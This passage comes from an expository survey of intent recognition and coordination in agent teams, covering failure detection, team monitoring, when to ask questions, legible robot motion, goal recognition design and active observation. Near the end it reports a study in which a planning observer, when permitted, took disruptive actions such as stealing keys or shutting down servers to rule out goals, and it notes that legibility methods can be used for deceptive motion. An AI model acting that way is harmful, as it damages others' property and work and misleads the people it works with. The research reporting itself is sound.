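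The scout alone would not always notice a misreading. If it were following F while the attackers followed J, it would see them flying, as it expected. The attackers would notice the problem, because under J the scout should have landed. Kaminka and Tambe define a key agent for two plans as a teammate whose behaviour reveals which of the two it is following. Any two rows in the table of plans differ in at least one column, so every pair of plans has a key agent.

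They prove that when every pair of plans has a key agent and every member watches the key agents, preferring agreement causes no false alarms and at least one member notices every disagreement. Suppose some members are following F and others W, and the attackers are key agents for that pair of plans. If an attacker is following F, the members following W will see that it has not landed. If it is following W, the members following F will see that it has. If it is following a third plan, its behaviour cannot fit both F and W, so at least one of the two groups will notice. Each member needs only one hypothesis about what a teammate is doing, and that hypothesis can be wrong.

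The guarantee depends on three conditions. The recogniser's list must include the true plan, which is the same assumption that caused problems when an agent's real goal was missing from the candidates. Every member must be able to see the key agents, which Kaminka and Tambe acknowledge is a strong requirement. The member that notices a failure must be able to correct it or alert the others.

Teammates are no longer guaranteed to notice a misreading when their roles look alike. Without the scout, one attacker could be on the ground waiting for a message while the other was on the ground obeying an order to halt, and each would think the other was following the same plan. Kaminka and Tambe suggest that designers identify such pairs of plans in advance and require the agents to communicate at those points.

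The proof also does not cover teams that split into subteams with different plans. In soccer, defenders and attackers are supposed to do different things, so an observer has to know who belongs to which subteam before it can treat a difference as a failure. In some tasks, teammates fail by doing the same thing, as when two helicopters that should take turns rise from behind a hill to fire at the same moment. For these tasks the two rules swap roles, so preferring agreement catches every failure and preferring disagreement avoids false alarms. The result for several observers does not extend to these tasks.

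### Noticing a failure without understanding it

A pilot that knows the team has split still has to work out why. Kaminka and Tambe's system infers what each pilot believes from the conditions that start and end its plan. F ends when a pilot sees the enemy, detects the waypoint or receives an order to halt. The faulty attacker is still following F, so it believes that none of these has happened. If its teammate has switched to W, the teammate must have detected the waypoint, so the faulty attacker can conclude that it missed the waypoint.

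If the recogniser chooses H instead, the faulty attacker will conclude that it missed an order to halt. In the tests, the diagnosis failed whenever the chosen hypothesis was wrong, even though the alarm was justified.

A pilot that finds the cause could adopt its teammate's plan without telling the others, who might never know that anything had gone wrong. But Kaminka and Tambe warned in *I’m OK, You’re OK, We’re OK*, a 1999 conference paper on the same system, that this can lead to deadlock or endless switching. If two pilots adopt each other's plans at the same time, they still disagree.

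Comparing plans also cannot reveal an error that everyone shares. If all three pilots miss the waypoint, their plans still match and they fly on together. The plans would also match after a cascade like the one in the kitchen, where everybody ended up making pasta. Comparing plans cannot detect a lack of progress either. In one variation of the radio failure, the scout never finds the enemy, and the whole team goes on waiting and searching as agreed.

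Disagreements may last a long time. Kaminka and Tambe used records of simulated soccer games to measure how long all members of a subteam took to agree again after the first player switched plans. The three defenders on their 1997 team took 57.5 time steps on average without communication and 6.8 with it. On their 1998 team, the averages were 13.0 and 4.0. Its players were better at reading the field, so they could more often work out the right plan without finding out what their teammates thought.

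The 1997 team lost to a fixed opponent by an average of 4.4 goals without communication and 3.4 with it. The 1998 team lost by an average of 2.1 and 1.5 goals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kaminka and Tambe concluded that the newer team could do without communication relatively safely, but an average difference of 0.6 goals over about 60 games does not rule out that the team played worse without it.

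### Listening to a team from outside

Teammates that run on computers in different places may not be able to see one another. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, built Overseer, a system that follows such a team by reading the messages its members send each other. They tested it on a simulated evacuation of civilians by 11 agents, including helicopter pilots and a route planner. The agents exchanged only about 100 messages in a run, or one for every 20 times an individual agent changed what it was doing. Regular reports from every agent would have required about 50,000 messages in 15 minutes.

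When Overseer tracked each agent separately, it was right less than 4% of the time. The researchers then had it assume that teammates agree. If one transport helicopter announces that it has started a new step, Overseer infers that the other transports have started it too and that the escorts have moved on to their part of the same larger plan.

Assuming that all teammates follow the same plan saves a great deal of computation. If each of 11 agents could follow any of 40 plans, there would be 40¹¹ combinations, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, but under this assumption there are only 40. Overseer can therefore use a single model for the whole team, and its work at a typical time step grows with the number of plans plus the number of agents, rather than their product.

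Overseer also uses silence as evidence. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to the helicopters having finished their route and begun landing, and its model assumes that one of them always announces this. If Overseer receives 90% of messages, receiving no announcement lowers that probability to 9%. Silence at the waypoint, by contrast, was about as likely when the team had split as when it agreed, because a pilot with a failed sensor did not know there was anything to announce.

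Overseer's accuracy averaged 84% over ten runs, ranging from 72% to 97%, when it combined agreement, expected messages and typical durations. In three of these runs, the researchers compared it with five novices and one expert, one of the paper's authors. Overseer did better than the novices in all three runs and the expert in two. When the researchers hid a random 10% of the messages from it, accuracy fell by less than 8% in two runs and by slightly more than 10% in the third.

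Because it assumes agreement, Overseer's model cannot represent two members of the same subteam following different plans, which is what happened to the helicopters. Kaminka and colleagues say that additional checks can still detect many such failures, but their accuracy tests did not measure this separately. Expected messages also helped less in two runs with more crashes and unresponsive agents, because Overseer had learned its message predictions from successful runs. Assuming agreement works well for showing an operator the progress of a coordinated team, but less well for detecting that coordination has failed.

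### Replanning when a teammate does something unexpected

An agent can also check its reading of a teammate by predicting what should happen next. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) describes an agent that does this in a version of the Overcooked kitchen. A neural network summarises how the teammate tends to behave and what it has done recently. A diffusion model then uses the summary to generate a plan of up to 64 steps for both agents. At each step, the agent compares what it observes with what the plan predicted. It makes a new plan only if the average squared difference exceeds 0.2 on a normalised scale.

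Given records of four earlier episodes with the same kind of teammate, this agent did about as well over 500 episodes of 200 steps as one that made a new plan at every step, but it made only about a third as many plans. It earned an average reward of 23.5, or slightly more than one soup per episode, compared with 10.9 for a version that ignored its teammate's characteristics. Without the records, it earned 12.5, compared with 10.6 for that version and 10.4 for a pair of agents trained with other partners. Sequeira and colleagues report that neither of these last two differences was statistically significant.

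When a prediction fails, the agent learns that its plan is out of date, but not why. It may have misread its teammate, or one of its own moves may have failed. If the summary of the teammate is wrong, the next plan may repeat the mistake. The check also misses a misreading for as long as it predicts the teammate's actions correctly. A helper who wrongly thinks a cook is making pasta will see nothing unusual when she fills a pot with water, and can notice the mistake only when she puts vegetables in it.

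### Who repairs errors in language-model teams?

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, examined records of 1,828 runs by teams of language models on tasks such as mathematics, programming and web research. They looked for local errors that did not by themselves decide the result. A language model found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. It also classified what happened to each error:

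| What happened to the error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that made it corrected it | 619 | 20.3% |
| The agent that made it found another way | 435 | 14.3% |
| A manager agent redirected the work | 298 | 9.8% |
| Another teammate repaired it | 42 | 1.4% |
| Nobody repaired it, and it carried forward | 536 | 17.6% |
| Minor or other, such as retries and abandoned actions | 1,114 | 36.6% |

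Agents corrected or worked around their own errors 25 times as often as ordinary teammates repaired those errors. This may be partly because these systems divide the work so that an agent usually sees its own failed action first, and a teammate may never see it. Manager agents, whose job includes following everyone's progress, stepped in seven times as often as other teammates.

Most of these errors were failed tool calls or poor choices of action, not misread intentions. Only 2.8% were misunderstandings, a category that includes an agent misunderstanding the task or its own role. But in one example, which resembles the helicopters' problem, a manager agent restarted a search because it failed to recognise that another agent had already reached the right web page.

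Errors carried forward unrepaired in 23% of cases in successful runs and 17% in failed ones, so a run's success did not show that the team had caught its errors. Huang and colleagues also restarted runs at the point of an error, either leaving the error in place or replacing it with a correction. In four of seven combinations of system and task, the correction turned 23 to 46 percentage points more of the failed runs into successes than restarting with the error in place did. In the other three, it made no clear difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and many of the agents ran on a smaller model, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger model's help.

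The counts are probably too low. Two people checked 45 of the runs. Both accepted 64 of the 73 errors they reviewed, but between them they found 21 more. Many of the missed or disputed cases depended on evidence far apart in the record. Misread intentions could easily be among them, because the error may become visible only when a teammate does something incompatible much later.

### A good score can hide poor cooperation

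Many teams judge how well they are working together by whether the task gets done. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (AAAI, 2026), Biswas, Palod and colleagues tested that assumption in Overcooked by counting useful handovers, in which one player's action makes the other's possible and the object ends up contributing to the goal. For example, one player puts an onion on the counter, and the other picks it up and cooks it in a soup. Handing the same onion back and forth does not count.

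One study tested agents trained by four methods to work with unfamiliar partners, using two kitchens. In the first, neither player could make soup alone. In the second, either player could, but passing onions across the counter was more efficient. When people played with the agents, teams that earned more in the first kitchen also made more useful handovers, with a correlation of 0.81, but the correlation was only 0.19 in the second.

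Two of the agents each earned 120 points in the second kitchen when paired with a copy of themselves, but one pair averaged ten useful handovers and the other fewer than two. A team of a human and an agent can still score well when the agent ignores every offer, because the person may do the work alone. The score then gives neither the person nor the designer any reason to suspect a misreading.

In the second kitchen, the agents failed to respond to between 70% and 98% of the human players' attempts to start a handover, depending on the training method. In the first kitchen, they failed to respond to 37% to 41%. In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues gave agents extra reward for useful handovers during training. The agents made more of them, but their task scores stayed about the same.

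An agent may ignore an offer without having misread it. The researchers counted placing an onion on the counter as an attempt to cooperate because the other player could pick it up, but the person who put it there may only have wanted to free their hands. Even when the offer was real, the agent may have recognised it and chosen to fetch its own onion. To separate these cases, researchers would have to ask the players what they intended and test what the agent inferred, as well as record what it did.

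## What makes a teammate easier to read?

The player who left an onion on the counter could have held it out instead, which would have made the offer clear. The agent could have asked whether the onion was for it, or moved closer to see what the player did next. The designer of the kitchen could have set aside one spot on the counter for handovers. Each remedy gives the observer evidence it would otherwise lack, but the remedies require effort from different parties.

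| Remedy | What it involves | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The observer puts a question to the observed agent | Both, because one stops to ask and the other to answer |
| Legible motion | The observed agent moves in a way that reveals its goal | The observed agent, if the clearer route is longer |
| Redesign | Someone changes the environment so that routes to different goals part sooner | Whoever makes the change, and anyone whose route becomes longer |
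| Active observation | The observer goes to look for evidence | The observer, which loses time for its own work |

### When a question can help

The soccer recogniser described earlier decides whether to ask by comparing the expected wait with a deadline. *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamworks* (Macke, Mirsky and Stone, 2021) also considers whether the answer would change what the helper does. A question can help only while the teammate's goal is unclear and the possible goals require different actions from the helper.

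Suppose a teammate starts at (0,0) on the grid from the second section, heading for A at (4,0) or B at (4,4), and a helper has to bring it the right tool. For each pair of goals, Mirsky, Macke and colleagues, in *A penny for your thoughts*, had already divided the task into three periods, which they call zones:

- The zone of information lasts as long as the teammate's moves might fit both goals. When the helper chooses its fifth step, it has seen four moves, and all of them may have been east. The zone therefore covers steps 1 to 5.
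- The zone of branching starts when the helper's best action depends on the goal. If both tools lie beyond a corridor three steps long, the helper walks down the corridor in either case and has to choose a direction at step 4. The zone runs from step 4 to the end.
- The zone of querying is the overlap between the two, which here is steps 4 and 5.

If the corridor were seven steps long, the helper would not have to choose until step 8. By then the teammate would have revealed its goal, so the helper would gain nothing by asking.

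These zones assume the longest possible ambiguity, which may be rare. Macke and colleagues therefore use the expected divergence point to estimate how long the ambiguity lasts on average. An agent heading for B leaves A's path after 1.8 moves on average, so the helper will usually know that B is the goal before it reaches the end of the corridor.

The value of a question q is the expected cost of the team's plan without it, minus the expected cost after hearing the answer:

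V(q) = E[cost] − Σᵣ P(r) × E[cost | r]

Here r stands for each possible answer. The helper should ask only if V(q) is greater than the cost of asking.

Suppose the teammate has moved east three times when the helper reaches the end of the corridor. An observer who counts paths gives A a probability of 14/15. If a wrong turn adds six steps to the helper's route, going for A's tool without asking adds 1/15 × 6 = 0.4 steps on average. A truthful answer would save them, so a question that takes one step is not worth asking, even though the helper is in the zone of querying. If A and B were still equally likely, a truthful answer would save three steps on average.

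### Fifty workstations and five toolboxes

Macke and colleagues tested their method in a simulated workshop, a 20-by-20 grid with 50 workstations and five toolboxes. A worker walks to one of the stations, and a fetcher has to bring the tool for that station from whichever toolbox holds it. The fetcher rules out a station when the worker takes a step that is not on a shortest path to it. It can also ask whether the worker's goal is in any set of stations it chooses. Neither agent can move during a question and its answer.

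In the main tests, a question counted as 0.5 steps plus an extra amount for each station it named. If that amount is 0.1, a question about three stations counts as 0.8 steps, and one that splits the 50 stations in half counts as 3. The fetcher may not need to split them in half, because it only has to know which toolbox to visit first. The method chooses which stations to name with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best questions found so far. If the fetcher does not know which action is best and no question is worth the steps, it waits instead of guessing.

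The researchers compared this fetcher with one that never asked, one that asked at random within the zone of querying, and two that followed simpler rules for choosing a question. They averaged the results over 100 random layouts:

- When the worker tended to choose distant stations, the new method did about as well as the simpler rules if naming stations was free, and much better as the price rose.
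- When all stations were equally likely and naming them was expensive, all but one of the other fetchers that asked questions did worse than the one that never asked.
- When the worker tended to choose nearby stations, its first few steps usually gave the goal away, and the fetcher that never asked did very well. The simpler rules were slightly better than the new method if naming stations was free, but only the new method consistently beat never asking as the price rose.

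The method took 8.9 seconds per simulation on average, compared with less than 0.23 seconds for the others. It also needed several hours of preparation for each layout to calculate the expected divergence point for every pair of goals. Macke and colleagues argue that the 8.9 seconds would matter little because talking to a person takes time anyway. The preparation is a greater obstacle for a robot entering an unfamiliar building.

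The results depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that the worker always takes a shortest path. If it walked round a puddle, the fetcher would permanently rule out the true station and then ask only about wrong ones. The second is that the worker always answers truthfully and the fetcher always hears the answer correctly. If one answer in ten were wrong in the corridor example, a helper that believed every answer would lose an average of 0.6 steps through wrong turns, not counting the time spent asking. That is less than the three steps it would lose by guessing between equally likely goals, but more than the 0.4 it would lose by assuming A after three moves east. If several helpers heard the same wrong answer, they would all misread the worker in the same way.

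The harm from interrupting someone is harder to estimate. In the simulation, a question delays the worker by one step and has no other effect. A question that breaks a surgeon's concentration may do much more harm than a short delay, and the surgeon may start to ignore a robot that asks too often.

### Asking only about what changes the route

*Uncertainty Mitigation and Intent Inference* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to a drone that takes spoken instructions. A person might tell the drone to fetch medicine from "the box" in a room with several boxes. If a language model finds more than one plausible box, the drone can compare them by size or distance, or ask the person which one they mean. It then works out the possible routes and asks about an obstacle only if the answer could change which route is best.

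The drone can ask about several obstacles at once, and it orders its questions to keep the expected penalty low. In the simulations, each question carried a penalty of 10 points, plus 1 for every object it covered. Suppose the shortest route passes through a fire and a net, and the drone can use it only if both are passable. The fire is passable with probability 5% and the net with probability 80%. Asking about both at once carries a penalty of 12. Asking about the fire first carries a penalty of 11, and the drone needs a second question only if the fire is passable, so the expected penalty is 11 + 0.05 × 11 = 11.55. Asking about the net first has an expected penalty of 11 + 0.80 × 11 = 19.8, because the drone would usually have to ask about the fire as well.

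Fang and colleagues tested a real drone with three commands, two of which did not specify the box:

| Drone | Success | Questions per command | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 33% | 0 | 8.8 s |
| Asks about every uncertainty | 100% | 2.7 | 13.4 s |
| Asks only when the answer matters | 100% | 1.3 | 11.8 s |

When the command was vague, the drone that never asked went to the nearest box, which was only an obstacle. Three commands in one room are too few to measure how often such a drone would fail elsewhere, but the pattern was the same in 25 simulated scenarios. The drone that never asked succeeded in 71% of the simple scenarios and 40% of the complex ones, while the other two succeeded in all of them.

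### Moving so that others can tell

In a second mode, Fang and colleagues' drone infers where a person is going from their position and direction of travel, without asking. The drone goes there too if the likely destination is a task for two, and chooses a different task if it is a task for one. In simulations with two human operators, the drone's leading guess was right 91% of the time when the operators moved purposefully and 71% when they deliberately moved ambiguously. The drone cannot yet switch to asking when its confidence drops, but Fang and colleagues plan to add this.

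An agent can make itself easier to read by choosing how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and correctly. A robot arm that reaches straight for the left of two cups is predictable, but if the cups are close together, an observer may not know which one it is reaching for until the end of the motion. If the arm swings out to the left first, the observer can tell sooner, but the motion is less predictable.

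Dragan and colleagues treat the lowest-cost path as the most predictable one. Their measure of legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal G along the way, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility = Σₜ P(G | path up to t) × f(t) / Σₜ f(t)

The weight f(t) is the time remaining, T − t, where T is the trip's total duration. For continuous motion, the sums become integrals.

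On the grid, an agent bound for B can be legible without taking a longer path. It has 70 shortest paths, each eight moves long, and half of them start north. No shortest path to A does, so after one move north an observer who counts paths is certain of B, and the path has a legibility of 1. If the agent instead goes east four times first, the probability of B falls to 33%, 18%, 7% and 1%, then jumps to 100% when the agent turns north on the fifth move. With the eight moves weighted 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, this path has a legibility of 0.35.

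An agent heading for A cannot reveal its goal by moving efficiently, because every efficient move towards A could also lead to B. A detour does not help either if the observer compares how inefficient the agent's moves are for each goal, since A can then tie with B but never rank above it.

The observer may still recognise A if it knows that agents bound for B try to be legible. If they always go north first, a single move east shows that the agent is going to A. This inference is less reliable when some agents don't follow the convention. If 80% of those bound for B follow it and the rest choose a shortest path at random, one move east gives A a probability of 91%. The other 9% is the probability that the agent is bound for B but doesn't follow the convention. An observer who believed that everyone followed it would be certain that such an agent was going to A.

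### How much exaggeration is too much?

In open space, a detour does help an agent bound for A. Dragan and colleagues assume that the probability of a goal falls exponentially with the extra cost that the path so far has added to the trip:

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−extra cost for G) × P(G)

The table below applies this formula to an agent that swings south on its way to A, with distance as the cost and equal priors. The probabilities are those at the halfway point of the trip. (The formula has a slightly different form from the one used for open space in the second section, so the figure for the straight path is also different.)

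| Halfway point | Length of trip to A | Probability of A | exp(−extra cost for A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), straight | 4.0 | 69% | 1.00 |
| (2, −1) | 4.5 | 82% | 0.62 |
| (2, −2) | 5.7 | 86% | 0.19 |
| (2, −3) | 7.2 | 88% | 0.04 |

The first unit of exaggeration raises the probability of A by 13 percentage points and lengthens the trip by 12%. The third raises it by only two points and lengthens the trip by a further 27%. As the swing grows, the path becomes a poor fit for both A and B, which the last column shows but the probabilities do not. A person watching may then conclude that the agent wants something else.

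Dragan and colleagues tested their model on people, and the results supported its prediction that predictability and legibility can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) then had a program search for the most legible path while limiting how far it could depart from what an observer would expect. In studies with novice users, exaggerating the motion within this limit made it more legible. Beyond the limit, people found the motion confusing and became much less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

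Legible motion also seems to help people who have to act on it. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested it in a physical task that people performed with a robot. The results suggested that when the robot's motion was predictable and legible, performance improved, the collaboration was more fluent, and people felt more trust and comfort.

### Robots that signal to robots

Robots without radio can use exaggerated movements to show one another what they intend to do. The robots in *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* choose moves partly to reduce their own and their teammates' uncertainty about who is doing what. Suppose three robots face two tasks, one for a single robot and one for a pair. There are three valid ways to divide the work, one for each robot that might work alone. A robot estimates how strongly every robot's movement,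 including its own, points to each task, and combines these estimates into a probability for each division. It then considers how its next move would look to the others and favours moves that would make the division clearer to them.

A signal is useful only if the teammate's sensors can detect it. Some of the robots could measure distances, while others could measure only angles. If a robot drives straight towards a teammate that measures only angles, the teammate sees almost no change, whereas a small step sideways is obvious. The method therefore requires every robot to know each teammate's sensor type. It also requires them all to know where the tasks are.

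In simulations, two to five robots had to meet at one of several points without communicating, with 50 trials for each combination of robots and meeting points. Robots that reasoned about their teammates' views succeeded more often than those that considered only their own, and their advantage grew with team size. In a laboratory, three wheeled robots faced two equally distant meeting points. They hesitated briefly, then took exaggerated paths towards the same one.

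These tests do not show how much of the benefit came from signalling, because the more successful robots differed from the others both in how they moved and in how they interpreted movement. To separate these effects, researchers could give robots the full method for interpreting their teammates but make them take the shortest path to their own task. The laboratory runs were demonstrations without a comparison group.

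### Changing the room

An observed agent may be too busy to signal, or may not know that anyone is watching. Goal recognition design makes its goal clearer without any effort from the agent. In 2014, Keren and colleagues proposed removing actions from an environment to reduce its worst-case distinctiveness, the longest an efficient agent can act without revealing its goal. They also gave a method for finding the best actions to remove.

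On the grid, the worst case is four steps east. If a designer puts up a fence that stops agents from going north from (4,0), an agent that takes a fourth step east can only be going to A, and the worst case falls to three. Extending the fence west to (3,0), (2,0) and (1,0) reduces it to two, one and finally zero. Agents bound for B now have to go north at the start, so the first move always reveals the goal. The shortest trips still take four moves to A and eight to B, but the number of shortest paths to B falls from 70 to 35. The fence also makes an agent bound for A easy to recognise, which no choice of path on the open grid could do.

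The airport example in the survey by Keren and colleagues uses an even simpler solution, a fountain just inside the entrance that makes passengers turn left or right at once. This cuts the maximum number of steps a passenger can take before their destination is clear from four to zero, and nobody has to walk further.

Reducing ambiguity sometimes makes trips longer. Suppose A is halfway along an eight-step corridor to B, and a separate bypass from the entrance reaches B in ten steps. Closing the corridor beyond A reduces the ambiguity from four steps to zero, but adds two steps to every trip from the entrance to B, even when no one is watching. A designer can rule out changes that lengthen the shortest trip to a listed goal, but this does not protect people with other starting points or destinations. On the fenced grid, someone going from (3,0) to (3,1) must walk five steps around the fence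 instead of one.

Finding the best change can also require a lot of computation, since 20 possible barriers give more than a million combinations. Keren and colleagues describe a method that starts with the two plans that stay ambiguous longest and considers only changes that affect them, because other changes leave that ambiguity in place.

Some changes make an agent easier to read without altering anyone's route. If part of the airport were out of view, a passenger could take one step past the fountain before an observer knew which way they had turned. A sensor beside the entrance would solve this. An observer that knows the environment better than the agent does can also share information. The agent in the second section believed there was a wall, so a sign showing that there is none would let it turn north earlier.

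A design can fail if people do not behave as the designer assumed. Passengers willing to walk four extra steps can get round the fountain and still hide where they are going, so the designer would need a longer barrier. In their 2020 survey, Keren and colleagues still described the move from theory to practice as future work.

### Going to look

In the fourth remedy, the observer does the extra work. Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, point out that most recognisers are designed for an observer that only watches, although watching may require the observer to move a camera or a robot, or take time from another task. They therefore plan the observer's own work and its information gathering together. The balance between the two depends on how much reward the observer gets for each, and *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) notes that Amato and Baisero set these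 rewards by hand.

Shvo and McIlraith (2020), in a paper also called *Active Goal Recognition*, use landmarks to decide where the observer should look. In their example, police with fixed cameras and one drone are searching for a suspect who may leave a city by plane, train or bus. The program lists the places the suspect must pass on the way to each exit and picks one that is on the list for as few exits as possible. If only the route to the airport has to pass the library, the drone flies to the library. If it finds the suspect there, an ordinary recogniser checks which exits have an efficient route through the library and rules out the others.

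Shvo and McIlraith compared active and passive observers on 15 problems in each of seven domains. They measured how much of the observed agent's plan remained unseen when the observer settled on the true goal. On average, 55% of the plan remained unseen for the passive observer and 68% for the active one. The gain ranged from 5.5 percentage points in the fleeing suspect domain to 21.8 in the dock-worker robots domain. When they cut off observations partway through, the passive observer stayed uncertain, while the active one eventually found the goal.

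The comparison favours the active observer because it leaves out the time needed to carry out the observer's plan. A drone that takes two minutes to reach the library is no use if the suspect will be at the airport in one minute. All the observed agents also followed optimal plans. On the open grid, the method could use only the start and the goals as landmarks. The observer could watch A's cell, but an agent bound for B may pass through it too.

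An active observer can also interfere with the agent it is observing. In some tests, Shvo and McIlraith let the observer take disruptive actions, such as stealing keys, shutting down servers or breaking vehicles. When it could, the planner made candidate goals impossible, because an agent cannot be pursuing a goal that is out of reach. A kitchen robot using this reasoning might unplug the kettle to rule out tea. In the main tests, they prevented this by removing every action that could affect a landmark of any candidate goal. They acknowledge that this rule is stricter than necessary, since it also forbids harmless actions that would help.

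### Clear to opponents as well

A teammate that moves legibly informs everyone who can see it, including opponents. A soccer player who turns early towards the left wing shows a teammate where to pass, but also shows a defender where to run. Fences and fountains have the same drawback, because they make people easier to read for any observer, including one they would rather avoid.

The methods for making goals clear can also hide them. Keren and colleagues note that agents who want privacy can use the calculation behind goal recognition design to find the path that stays ambiguous longest. Dragan extended her model of legible motion to deception. On the open grid, an agent bound for B can mislead a rival without lengthening its route by first going east four times, after which an observer who counts paths is 99% certain it is going to A. This misleads its teammates just as much, unless it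 can tell them privately where it is going, which the helicopter pilots in the previous section could not always do.
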